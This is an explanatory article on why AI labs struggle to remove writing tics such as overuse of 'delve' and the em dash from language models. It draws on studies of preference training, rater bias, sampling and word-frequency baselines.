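# Why AI labs struggle to remove unwanted writing habits from language models

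## How a language model acquires writing habits, and the argument that they cannot all be removed

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, use certain words, punctuation marks and sentence patterns far more often than people do. The em dash is the best-known example. Many readers find these habits tiresome, and the chatbots' developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, try to remove them through further training or instructions. Some of these attempts succeed with the targeted habit, but the next version of the model tends to have new ones. According to a common argument, this will always happen because developers can correct only what somebody has noticed, and nobody can test a model for everything.

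### From probabilities to prose

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. Software then randomly selects one token, weighted by these probabilities, and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation for the next position. After the words "The results were", the token "clear" might have a probability of 8 percent, "mixed" 5 percent and "purple" almost none. An answer of 300 words takes about 400 selections.

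The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. They are arranged in large grids, which IBM's *What does AI look like?* compares to spreadsheets. A writing habit, such as overusing em dashes, is a slightly higher probability of certain words or punctuation across many contexts. It depends on many parameters at once, so an engineer cannot remove it by deleting a single number.

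The rule for drawing tokens can enlarge such a surplus. Developers usually set a "temperature", T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose two words compete for a position at 60 and 40 percent. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the split becomes 69 to 31, and as T approaches zero the first word wins every time. Root.cz's *AI si vždy z čísel mezi 1 a 10 vybere 7* describes an experiment in which a preference was amplified this far. People asked to pick a number from 1 to 10 somewhat favour 7, while the six models tested, in Czech and in English, always answered 7. The article attributes this to models strongly exaggerating the human preference found in their training sources. A low temperature would have the same effect, and the experiment is too small to distinguish between the two explanations.

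### The stages that shape a style

Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses by far the most text. Developers feed the model web pages, books and other writing and have it predict each next token. After every batch, an algorithm changes the parameters to give the actual next token a higher probability, which lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens). The model learns style this way, along with grammar and facts. In discussing punctuation, McGill University says that a structure that appears often in the text can become a lasting trait of the output if nobody adjusts it later.

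Frequency in the source text can hardly be the whole explanation, though. A model that reproduced its sources exactly would use each pattern as often as people do. In *The 100,000 whys of AI*, lcamtuf (2026) reports that fellow engineers have used this argument to claim that machine text should be indistinguishable from human text under any statistical test. Goedecke argues in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?* that if models used em dashes at the human rate, readers would notice them no more than other punctuation, yet they plainly do. Something between the source text and the finished answer must raise the rate. It may be the selection of training text, the rule for sampling words, or later training.

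In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on example answers written by people or other models, and the model learns to imitate them. The algorithm is much the same as in pretraining, but the dataset is far smaller and more uniform, so the style of a few contributors can outweigh that of the web as a whole.

In preference training, a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer usually uses many such choices to build a reward model, which predicts which answers raters will pick, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and directly raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, describes how constant reinforcement can turn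 clarity, courtesy, completeness and order, which are marks of a good answer, into a routine of affirming the user, listing points and then summarizing them.

Training on a reward model is one form of reinforcement learning, which developers also use with other scores, such as whether a program passes its tests. The model generates answers, known as rollouts. A scoring procedure gives each rollout a number, the reward signal, and training raises the probability of rollouts that scored better than the rest. The update usually covers the whole answer, so any wording that tends to occur in high-scoring rollouts becomes more probable, even if it contributed nothing to the score.

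A system prompt is a block of standing instructions that precedes the user's message and changes none of the model's parameters. OpenAI calls one kind a developer prompt. Willison (2026) reproduced a passage from the system prompt of Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, about export controls that came after the model's training data. The passage supplies the facts and tells the model how to discuss them. An instruction to avoid em dashes would work the same way. It would shift the model's probabilities only while it was in the prompt, and the habit would remain in the parameters.

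### What counts as a tic

A tic is a word, punctuation mark or sentence pattern that a model uses far more often than comparable human writers do and that readers or developers do not want. Whether a habit is unwanted depends on taste, but overuse can be measured against a human comparison text, called the baseline. The rate ratio is the model's rate of use divided by the rate in the baseline.

If "pivotal" occurs 20 times in one million words of human articles and 150 times in 500,000 words of a model's articles, the model's rate is 300 per million and the rate ratio is 300 / 20 = 15. Freeburg, an independent researcher cited by McGill University, found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used em dashes at 3.28 times the human rate in standard essays. Graphite, a marketing company, calls a pattern a "tell" if its ratio is above two, according to Punto Informatico's *Come riconoscere un testo scritto dall'AI,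 lo studio di Graphite*.

The ratio of model use to human use doesn't show how much a pattern annoys readers, because it doesn't measure how often they see it. A rare word with a ratio of 15 may appear once in a hundred answers, while a common construction with a ratio of 3 appears in every second paragraph. Ratios for rare patterns are also unreliable. If a phrase appears twice in the human text and 20 times in a model text of equal length, the ratio is 10, but one more human use would lower it to 6.7.

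Much depends on the baseline, starting with its genre. Alex Reinhart, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, and his team prompted models with extracts from television scripts, academic articles and other kinds of writing. The models adapted their style to the occasion much less than people do, according to the university's *is it human or is it ai*. A count that compared chatbot essays with novels would therefore mix the differences between machine and human writing with those between essays and novels.

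The age of the baseline also matters, because human usage can change. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) reports a University of Southern California study that found the diversity of writing styles in journals, local news and social media fell sharply after ChatGPT's release. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development analysed 740,249 hours of content and found that words typical of ChatGPT had become more common in everyday conversation. If human use of "pivotal" in the invented example rose from 20 to 60 per million, the ratio would fall from 15 to 5 without any change in the model. A baseline from before ChatGPT's release avoids this problem.

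### Why a rater of single answers misses overuse

Very few of these habits are mistakes in themselves, and they become noticeable through repetition. In *The Optionality Trap*, Lamba quotes a passage with two em dashes from a 1999 book and judges that most editors would accept both. Lamba would not have noticed them three years earlier, but they stand out now because language models have produced so many. lcamtuf illustrates the same point with a collage of about 150 children's book covers that Amazon returns for the search "100000 whys". No single title or cover looks inhuman, and the sameness is visible only when they are seen together. Similarly, 7 is an acceptable answer to a request for a number between 1 and 10, and the habit shows only when a model's answers are compared.

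Suppose people use a phrase once in every 5,000 words and a model uses it ten times as often, once in every 500. If answers are 250 words long, about 39 percent of the model's answers will contain the phrase at least once, compared with about 5 percent of human answers. A rater who sees the phrase once in an answer has no reason to object, because one human answer in twenty would contain it too. The difference is obvious over 200 answers, where the expected counts are 100 for the model and 10 for people, but a rater who sees only one answer doesn't have those totals.

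Asking raters to compare two answers does little to correct an overused phrase. If both answers come from the same model, both may contain the phrase, and the rater's choice then gives no information about it. If only one contains it, and the phrase makes that answer slightly warmer or clearer, the rater is right to pick that answer. The same is true of the next pair, because raters are not asked whether the phrase has appeared too often across answers.

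Training by scores has the same gap. An ordinary reward signal, r(x, y), scores one answer to one prompt, but overuse is a property of the whole collection of answers. Once someone has identified an overused phrase, a developer can subtract points for each use, and the rate will fall. To decide how far it should fall, the developer has to count the phrase across many answers and compare the rate with a human baseline.

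Overuse is easier to catch when it occurs within one answer. 爱范儿 reports that an earlier Claude model averaged 6.4 em dashes per reply in a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. A rater could notice that in a single reading, but not a habit that appears once per answer across many answers.

### The argument and its two readings

The case against complete removal starts from this blind spot. Its premises are these:

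1. A model has a very large number of overused patterns.
2. A fix acts on patterns that somebody has named.
3. The other patterns stay, and a substitute may take the place of the one that the fix removed.
4. The training of each new version creates new patterns.
5. A test suite, the set of prompts and measurements that a developer runs before release, is finite, so some patterns pass unnoticed.

Therefore every release has recognizable habits.

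Greg Druck, Graphite's chief AI officer, gave the news site TechCrunch a short version of the argument that these habits cannot all be removed in autumn 2026. According to Punto Informatico's Italian account, he said that labs manage to remove the most glaring habits, but others appear, and each model version has its own. He suspects that developers have less control over these habits than people suppose, because the models have billions of parameters and developers can run only a finite number of tests, so something always gets through. In the German account in Heute, an Austrian newspaper, he said only that some things slip through. That is a much weaker claim, because "always" implies that testing never catches everything.

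On the first premise, *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) counted thousands of patterns in current models. Many kinds of overuse have no popular name. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) compared text from leading models with paraphrases and found that the models overuse rare word sequences, verbs made from nouns, inanimate subjects, and relative clauses without "that" (as in "the plan the board rejected"). The effects were smaller in essays and varied between models. Few readers would think to put such constructions on a list of faults, and the second premise concerns what gets onto that list.

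The third premise is based on the fact that a model that no longer writes "crucial" still writes about important things, so the probability that "crucial" has lost goes to other words, perhaps mostly to "pivotal". The fourth is based on how models are updated. A new version usually involves new example answers, new comparisons and new reward signals, any of which can favour a wording by accident.

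Evidence for the fifth premise comes mostly from safety testing, where failures matter more. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, quotes the American and British AI safety institutes as saying that they had limited time and resources for their joint evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and that longer testing could have widened the findings. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that by July 2026 some testers had days where they used to have weeks, and that the computing costs of good tests were becoming prohibitive. Developers probably don't spend more on finding unwanted writing habits than on safety testing.

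The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that readers will notice the patterns a test suite misses, since a pattern makes a release recognizable only if readers notice it. This is plausible for a chatbot with millions of users, who together see far more answers than any tester does, but it may not hold for every one of thousands of patterns.

The argument can be read weakly, as showing that fixing a list of faults is not enough, or strongly, as showing that no method can ever eliminate the habits. In line with the strong reading, Heute says the experts in general doubt that telltale constructions will ever disappear completely.

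A simple calculation shows how the two readings differ. Suppose one version of a model has N tics, the developer removes a fraction f of them before the next version, and c new ones arise in the meantime, including substitutes for those removed. The next version then has (1 − f)N + c tics. If f and c stay constant, the number settles at c/f. With 500 new tics per version and half of the old ones removed each time, it settles at 1,000. The weak reading requires only that f stay below one as long as developers work from a list. The strong reading requires that c stay above zero whatever the method, and that no test suite catch all the new tics before release. A method that changed a model's whole style at once, without naming individual patterns, could therefore refute the strong reading but not the weak one. The eight cases that follow range from one word to the release of a whole model and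 bear on both readings.

"Eliminated" also needs a standard. Most individual authors would probably use some patterns more than twice as often as the average across thousands of articles by other people, so human writers might also fail a test that allows no pattern above that ratio. It would be fairer to test whether a model's habits stand out more than one person's do, or whether readers can still recognize the model by them.

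## The word "delve": how preference training enlarges a small liking

In 2020 the word "delves" appeared about once in every five million words of the abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. By the first months of 2024 it was almost 70 times as common, probably because scientists had begun to write with ChatGPT. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) consider preference training the most likely explanation for the chatbot's frequent use of this word and others like it. Raters may like such words slightly, and training may turn that into a strong habit. "Delve" would then illustrate the argument's fourth premise, in which training a new version favours a wording by accident.

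### Finding the overused words

Juzek and Ward used a set of 26.7 million PubMed abstracts to compare word frequencies in 2020 and 2024. About 7,300 words had become significantly more common. They went down the list from the steepest increase, skipping words whose rise had an obvious cause, such as "omicron", until they had 50 whose rise they could not explain.

An unexplained increase in a word's use may have nothing to do with chatbots. "Mash" became ten times as common, though ChatGPT is not known for overusing it. Juzek and Ward therefore had ChatGPT-3.5 summarize 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were also significantly more frequent in the chatbot's abstracts than in the originals. Four of the 21 are forms of "delve", and the others include "intricate", "underscores", "showcasing" and "realm". ChatGPT-3.5 used "delves" 183 times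 per million words, about 570 times the rate in PubMed over all years (0.32 per million).

### Where the habit could come from

The model's pretraining text seems unlikely to explain its overuse of words like "delves". OpenAI has not published that text, so Juzek and Ward counted these words in its likely sources. "Delves" occurred 3.2 times per million words in preprint abstracts, 0.8 times in a collection of mostly news texts and 0.5 times on Wikipedia. A model that used the word at any of these rates would hardly ever write it.

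These counts leave out the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, which the researchers could not inspect. Such data can produce a tic. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's recurring stories about lighthouses and a man named Elias to 3,053 stories in the data for its later training.

To test the role of the model's architecture and algorithms, Juzek and Ward compared the Base and Chat versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Only the Chat version went through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. They measured how unpredictable texts were to each version, as entropy per word. For the Base version, human abstracts (1.616) and ChatGPT's abstracts (1.633) were about equally unpredictable. For the Chat version, ChatGPT's abstracts (0.886) were clearly more predictable than human ones (1.051). Since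 both versions have the same architecture, the later training must account for the change. But ChatGPT's abstracts differ from human ones in many ways besides the 21 words, and in Llama 3 the Chat version's gap shrank to almost nothing (1.165 against 1.174).

The paper has only a small online study of human feedback. ChatGPT-3.5 rewrote each short abstract twice, once with at least three of the 21 words and once with none, and 201 people in India chose between the versions. They slightly favoured the versions without the words, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.174). When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they preferred the other version more clearly (p = 0.023). They had no detectable preference in the remaining pairs.

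Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with chatbots. They also fault their own method, because forcing "surpasses" into an abstract where it doesn't fit the content makes the abstract worse. The study neither supports nor refutes the explanation.

### A second test with 400 raters

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried again with better material. They compared two versions of Llama 3.2: Base, and Instruct, which Meta had also trained on human preferences with DPO. Each continued about 9,850 PubMed abstracts from the halfway point. "Nuanced" occurred 0.6 times per million words in Base's text and 51.4 times in Instruct's. The verb "underscore" occurred 4.3 times per million words in Base's text and 124.9 times in Instruct's.

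The paper reports the first of these as an increase of 8,342 percent, but the percentage means little because it started from 0.6 per million, which is about one occurrence in a text of 2.3 million words. The number of affected words is better evidence. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and 813 of them significantly more often than the human authors did in the second halves of the same abstracts.

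Instruct had both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so the comparison cannot show which of them caused the overuse. The paper argues that, apart from preference training, no difference between the versions is known to cause overuse. Liu, cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, gives this some support, finding that supervised fine-tuning preserved the variety of a model's answers while DPO, a preference training method, reduced it. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and the dataset.

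For the rater experiment, Llama Instruct wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. Juzek and Ward gave each version a score that rose with every word Instruct uses more often than Base, weighted by the size of the increase. They then paired the highest-scoring version of each abstract with the lowest-scoring one and kept the 30 pairs with the widest gaps, matched for length. They had already discarded every version that contained one of the 21 words from the first study, because many people had come to dislike "delve". The experiment therefore tests whether raters like words of this kind, such as "nuanced", but not whether they like "delve".

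The 400 participants came from countries where English is an official or common language, 90 percent of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia. They were recruited there because technology companies often hire raters in these regions. Nearly half failed the checks for attention and reading speed. The others picked the version with more of the overused words in 52.4 percent of their 4,039 choices.

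A chi-square test puts the probability of such a result from coin tosses below 1 percent. However, that test assumes the choices are independent, and each person made up to 20 of them, with everyone judging the same 30 pairs. The paper also reports a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It estimates the preference at 0.524 with a z-value of 33.2, which the paper presents as confirmation. But that z-value measures the distance from zero, and raters with no preference would score 0.5. The two figures imply a standard error of 0.524 / 33.2 = 0.016, so the estimate is 1.5 standard errors from 0.5. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight, so the experiment does not establish the liking, although it is plausible.

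Juzek and Ward noticed one exception afterwards. Raters chose the high-scoring version only 46.6 percent of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5 percent for the other pairs. Perhaps the raters had begun to recognize that word too.

### How training enlarges a preference

The mathematics of preference training shows how a preference as small as 52.4 percent could turn a word into a hallmark of a chatbot.

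Let π_ref(y | x) be the starting model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, and π(y | x) the probability after training. Training with a reward model usually aims to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over the trained model's own answers. The second term is a penalty for leaving the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π / π_ref) over those answers. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they move apart. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the model could settle on a few odd answers that the reward model happens to overrate.

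At the best possible π, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the total. A little more probability on answer y changes the total at the rate r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − β, so this quantity must be the same for every answer. Solving for π gives

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. DPO aims at the same optimum.

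Suppose a word appears in 1 percent of the starting model's answers, and every answer containing it earns a bonus of 3β, with rewards otherwise equal. The formula multiplies the weight of those answers by e³, or about 20, which raises it from 0.01 to about 0.201. The other answers keep their weight of 0.99, so the share of answers containing the word rises to 0.201 / (0.201 + 0.99), or about 17 percent.

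Whether 3β is a large bonus depends on β. In the standard Bradley-Terry model of paired choices, a rater picks answer A over answer B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)). A preference of 52.4 percent then means a reward difference of ln(0.524 / 0.476) = 0.096, which equals 3β if β is 0.032. With β at 0.1, the same preference would multiply the odds by only 2.6, and the word would appear in 2.6 percent of answers instead of 17. So a slight preference becomes a conspicuous habit only if the penalty is weak. Juzek and Ward's raters were also judging whole abstracts full of such words, so the bonus for any single word would be smaller.

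The calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum, which real training only approaches, and that the reward model has learned exactly how much the raters like the word. It also assumes that the word earns the same bonus in every context, but a reward model may favour "delves" in a summary of a paper and not in a recipe. Under the formula, an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, so training cannot create a habit from nothing.

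Repeated rounds of training can make the word much more common. If the developer starts another round from the trained model with the same bonus, the odds rise 20-fold again and the word appears in 80 percent of answers. After a third round, it appears in 99 percent. But if the developer always measures the penalty against the original model, further rounds with the same reward leave the share at 17 percent. The growth also depends on raters continuing to like the word once it is common.

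### The pull of familiar wording

Raters may also favour whatever sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people tend to prefer text that they can process easily and to consider it more truthful. To look for the bias in training data, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people had rated answers for correctness and for overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. Zhang and colleagues then fitted the equation

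r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r is the helpfulness rating, r_true is the real usefulness of the answer and ε is noise. The term log π_ref is the log-probability that a pretrained model assigns to the wording, which measures how typical it is. If raters ignored familiarity, α would be zero. The estimates of α with two different pretrained models were 0.57 ± 0.07 and 0.65 ± 0.07. Correctness is only one part of usefulness, and typical answers may also have been clearer or better organized. Even so, the bias is much better established than the preference in Juzek and Ward's experiment.

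Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally useful answers, the trained model raises the starting probabilities to the power γ and rescales them, just as lowering the sampling temperature does. If α equals β, then γ is 2, which is equivalent to a temperature of 0.5. A better reward model would not help, because it would reproduce the raters' bias more accurately. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that more data of the same kind would not help either.

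Typicality bias explains why answers become alike, but it doesn't easily explain "delve". The word was rare in human abstracts, and Juzek and Ward's other examples were rare in the output of Llama Base. Raising probabilities to a power above one favours the most likely wording, which would usually be "examines" or "explores". For "delve" to become common, raters must have liked it for some other reason, or it must have come from the example answers.

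Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy in which the user asks the model for five answers with their probabilities instead of a single answer. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two thirds of the variety the model had before preference training. The instruction names no word or phrase, so it avoids the weakness of fixes that work from a list. But the researchers measured variety of meaning, and a model can write five different stories that all use "delve".

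### A causal claim without a training experiment

The idea that rewards cause tics has spread faster than the evidence for it. *The Rise of Verbal Tics in Large Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) states it as a finding. The paper describes 160,000 answers from eight models in English and Chinese, and scores the models on one index that combines tics, flattery, repetition and lack of variety. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 0.590 and DeepSeek V3.2 lowest at 0.295. From these results, the paper concludes that models learn to give formulaic, flattering answers because such answers receive higher rewards.

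The study does not test that step. The researchers trained no model, measured no reward and did not compare any model before and after preference training. Their most prominent statistic is a correlation of −0.87 across models between flattery and how natural the answers seemed to readers, which does not show how the flattery arose. Their raters gave the highest marks for helpfulness to Claude Opus 4.7, which had the second-lowest score on the index. If people rewarded tics, a model with a high score would more likely have come first, although the models also differ in many other ways.

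The data also have problems. Wu and colleagues say they collected all answers between 1 and 15 March 2026, but GitHub's *Claude Opus 4.7 is generally available* (2026) announced that model's rollout in mid-April. The text gives Claude's flattery score of 0.312 as the lowest, but the paper's results list 0.298 for DeepSeek. A revised version, with sources up to 1 October 2026, is described as a critical review. Its conclusion does not mention rewards and describes direct evidence on the newest models as uneven. Wu and colleagues suggest a cause that others have studied better, and they add no evidence for it.

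### The raters' English

A popular explanation for "delve" is that raters rewarded a word that was ordinary in their own English but strange to readers in Britain or the United States. Juzek and Ward report that Alex Hern of *The Guardian* proposed in 2024 that the word might be more common in the English of African countries such as Nigeria, where companies had hired workers to judge answers.

Juzek and Ward checked the International Corpus of English, which has samples of about one million words for most of the national varieties it covers. They found no variety in which the 21 words were especially frequent. This is only weak evidence against a regional preference for them, because the samples are too small for such rare words. At PubMed's rate of 0.32 per million, a sample would most likely contain no instances of "delves", and a regional rate ten times as high would produce only about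 three.

The experiments with raters do not settle the question either, because all participants lived in India, Africa or Southeast Asia and neither study had a comparison group from Britain or the United States. Juzek and Ward wrote in 2025 that later research had not substantiated the conjecture.

They offer two alternative explanations. Raters tend to be young, and almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so the models may have picked up the taste of a younger generation. Or raters who skim unfamiliar text under time pressure may take words like "intricate" as a sign of quality. A study that gave the same pairs of texts to people of different ages and countries, with and without a time limit, could distinguish between these explanations.

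### The decline of "delve"

In 2024 Juzek and Ward repeated their abstract-writing test with GPT-4o-mini, a newer OpenAI model, using the same summaries. The figures are occurrences per million words.

| Word | PubMed | ChatGPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.32 | 183 | 23 |
| delve | 0.98 | 19 | 18 |
| boasts | 0.16 | 5 | 0.6 |
| groundbreaking | 1.0 | 39 | 18 |
| intricate | 6.2 | 163 | 316 |
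| emphasizing | 9.9 | 138 | 368 |
| underscores | 4.9 | 60 | 1,049 |
| underscore | 7.9 | 18 | 1,365 |

The four forms of "delve" together fell by four fifths, from 218 to 42 per million, though the newer model still used "delves" about 70 times as often as PubMed's authors. The three forms of "underscore" became 31 times as frequent. The full group of 21 words, which includes "delve", almost quadrupled from about 1,100 to 4,250 per million. This fits the claim that new versions bring new habits. It isn't clear that "underscore" replaced "delve", since "delves into" is used to introduce a topic and "underscores" to draw a lesson from a result.

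A later count by Wu and colleagues gives a different impression, listing "delve" among the most frequent English tics in their eight models from 2026. But they don't report how often people use the word, and the problems with their data make the result hard to rely on.

Juzek and Ward could only guess at the cause of the decline. OpenAI had publicly acknowledged the overuse in April 2024 and may have intervened. Raters may also have turned against the word independently, as the participants in India did when an abstract opened with it. By the same formula, a penalty of 3β in a new round of training would take a word from 17 percent of answers back to 1 percent, but it would not affect "underscore" if nobody had yet objected to that word. The test may also have contributed, because the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to act as a world-leading scientist, although a smaller check of GPT-4o with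 an ordinary role gave similar results. Choosing between these explanations would require training records like those OpenAI later used to trace GPT-5's goblin metaphors to a single reward.

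## The em dash: a known habit almost removed

The em dash (—) has a better-documented history than "delve", because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has spoken publicly about its rise and an attempt to curb it. Writers use it for an aside or a break in thought, where a comma, colon, bracket or full stop would often work as well. By late 2026 several leading models hardly used it.

### A habit that resisted instructions

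GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT in 2022, used few em dashes. Goedecke estimates that GPT-4o used about ten times as many in 2024, and GPT-4.1 used even more. In *Dash It All! Is AI Em Dash Addiction Real?*, Chambers quotes Altman's later explanation that "a lot of users like em dashes, so we added more em dashes", and that there were now probably too many.

In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, usually ten per model, and counted the em dashes. GPT-4o used 4.12 per 1,000 words and GPT-4.1 used 10.62. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23 and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. GPT-4o was therefore only a little above the human average, and even GPT-4.1 had a lower rate than the highest of the human essays.

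Users who disliked em dashes found it hard to stop ChatGPT from using them. Goedecke points to a thread on OpenAI's forum where people share their failed attempts. In November 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would finally obey a custom instruction to avoid em dashes, which Lamba quotes him as calling a "small-but-happy win". Brewster (2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.1. A custom instruction is a preference that a user saves and ChatGPT receives with every conversation. Altman's announcement included no change for users who had not saved such an instruction.

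Freeburg tested how well four models follow this kind of instruction. The first prompt had no restrictions. The second banned markdown, the plain-text code for headings, lists and bold type. The third kept that ban and added the sentence "Do not use em dashes." The figures are em dashes per 1,000 words.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 0.75 | 8.46 | 8.66 | 11.51 |
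| No markdown | 0.15 | 0.19 | 4.75 | 8.20 |
| No markdown, no em dashes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.57 | 3.86 |

Even when told not to use em dashes, GPT-4.1 used more of them than the average human essay. In texts of 5,000 words, it used 6.97 per 1,000 words. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released after Altman's announcement, used none under the ban. It also used few without any instruction, so OpenAI had probably lowered the default rate too. The exact figures are uncertain, since GPT-5.4 averaged 1.43 per 1,000 words in Freeburg's main test and 0.75 in this one.

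### Explanations for the surplus

Some theories trace the habit to how language models generate text. One is that an em dash is a safe next token because almost anything can follow it, and another is that it saves tokens. Goedecke objects that GPT-3.5 generated text in the same way but did not overuse em dashes.

Meta's open Llama models are further evidence against such theories. Chambers sent the same five prompts to 27 models on Amazon's Bedrock service, and the eight Llama models produced no em dashes in 40 answers. The prompts asked for about 100 words each, so each model wrote only about 500 words. A person writing at Freeburg's average human rate would use 1.6 em dashes in that space, and would use none about one time in five if the marks fell at random. The result therefore means little for any single model, but chance is a poor explanation for all eight, which together wrote about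 4,000 words and would be expected to use 13 em dashes at the human rate. Freeburg's larger sample is more convincing. Two Llama models wrote about 40,000 words without an em dash, so a developer can evidently build a fluent model that lacks the habit.

Goedecke's preferred explanation is that the models were trained on old books. Between 2022 and 2024, AI companies began to scan printed books to get more high-quality text. Court filings show that Anthropic started in February 2024, and Goedecke assumes that OpenAI did something similar. Many of those books may date from the nineteenth century, when English writers used more dashes. According to a punctuation study that Goedecke cites, dash use peaked in 1860 at about 0.35 percent of the word count, compared with 0.25 to 0.275 percent in recent decades.

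These numbers are too small to explain the whole surplus. A model that wrote like the books of 1860 would use 3.5 em dashes per 1,000 words, a third of GPT-4.1's rate. Even *Moby-Dick* has only about eight per 1,000 words, based on Goedecke's count of 1,728. Old books could have raised the starting rate a little, but something else must have raised it further. Goedecke calls the theory largely speculation and wonders why, if models learned their punctuation from that period, the rest of their writing doesn't sound like Melville.

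Freeburg suspects that the habit comes from markdown files, which are common in the web text that developers use for pretraining. These files use dashes and hyphens to separate sections and list items, so a model might learn to treat any dash as a divider between units of text. On this theory, the em dash survives a ban on markdown because it is also ordinary punctuation.

The experiments give the theory mixed support. In Freeburg's main test, an instruction to write flowing prose without markdown lowered GPT-4.1's em dash rate by only 14 percent and DeepSeek V3's by 22 percent, as the theory predicts. But Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell by 98 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell to zero, although the instruction did not mention dashes. In those two models the em dash seems connected with formatting, but it did not survive the ban on markdown. Freeburg also concedes that the theory is hard to refute,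 because later training can be said to have amplified the tendency in any model that uses many em dashes and suppressed it in any model that uses none.

The Base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had only pretraining, used four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the Instruct version used none in 9,241. The Base version's rate of 0.49 per 1,000 words is about a seventh of the human average, so pretraining had not made this model overuse them. Freeburg sees the four as a sign of a latent tendency that Meta's later training removed, but four is a very small number to judge from.

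This leaves later training as the most likely source. Raters' regional English is probably not the reason, because Goedecke found em dashes in a Nigerian dataset at only 0.022 percent of the word count, less than a tenth of the general rate. Raters and users may have liked the mark because it looked polished or conversational. Altman's remark is the most direct evidence for this, though it doesn't make clear whether OpenAI added em dashes through example answers, rewards or both. Chambers also found that em dash use in Palmyra, a model from the company Writer, jumped from none in version X4 to 21.7 per 1,000 words in X5. Five short prompts are enough to detect a jump of that size, but Writer may have changed the pretraining text too.

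### The fall below the human rate

The largest measured drop is in Anthropic's Claude models. Franzen (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that, in Graphite's comparison of machine-written and human articles, Claude Opus 5 used 2.92 em dashes per 1,000 words. Its successor, Opus 5.5, used 0.015, or about one in every 67,000 words. Druck found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88 percent less often than people did before ChatGPT, and that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was also far below the human rate.

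According to Druck, however, Opus 5 was already close to the human rate in these articles, so there was little surplus to remove. Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers, analysed chat replies from August and September 2026. IT之家's *AI 写作特征减少* (2026) reports that Arena found 15.2 em dashes per 1,000 words for Opus 5 and 0.8 for Opus 5.5. Opus 5 thus used em dashes five times as often in chat as in Graphite's articles, so a developer who had tested only articles would have seen no problem with it.

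If the aim was to match human writing, the fix went too far. The lowest rate among Freeburg's eight human essays, 0.33 em dashes per 1,000 words, was 22 times Opus 5.5's rate in Graphite's articles. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), uses an em dash in a sentence about a code migration. Readers tired of em dashes may not mind their absence, and underuse does not count as a tic, but near-total absence can still help identify a model. A single article without em dashes is weak evidence because many people write such articles, but 100 articles without any would be unusual for a group of human authors.

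The human rate is hard to pin down, and it is changing. In a sample of 1,276 leading essays from 143 publications on the newsletter platform Substack, Brewster counted about one em dash per 1,000 words before ChatGPT and nearly five in the first months of 2026. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (Czuma, 2026) reports that em dashes have also become more common in medRxiv preprints, which are medical papers that have not yet gone through peer review. Authors may be using chatbots or picking up their habits. Opus 5's rate of 2.92 is about three times that of the older Substack essays but lower than that of the recent ones. Opus 5.5's rate is far below both.

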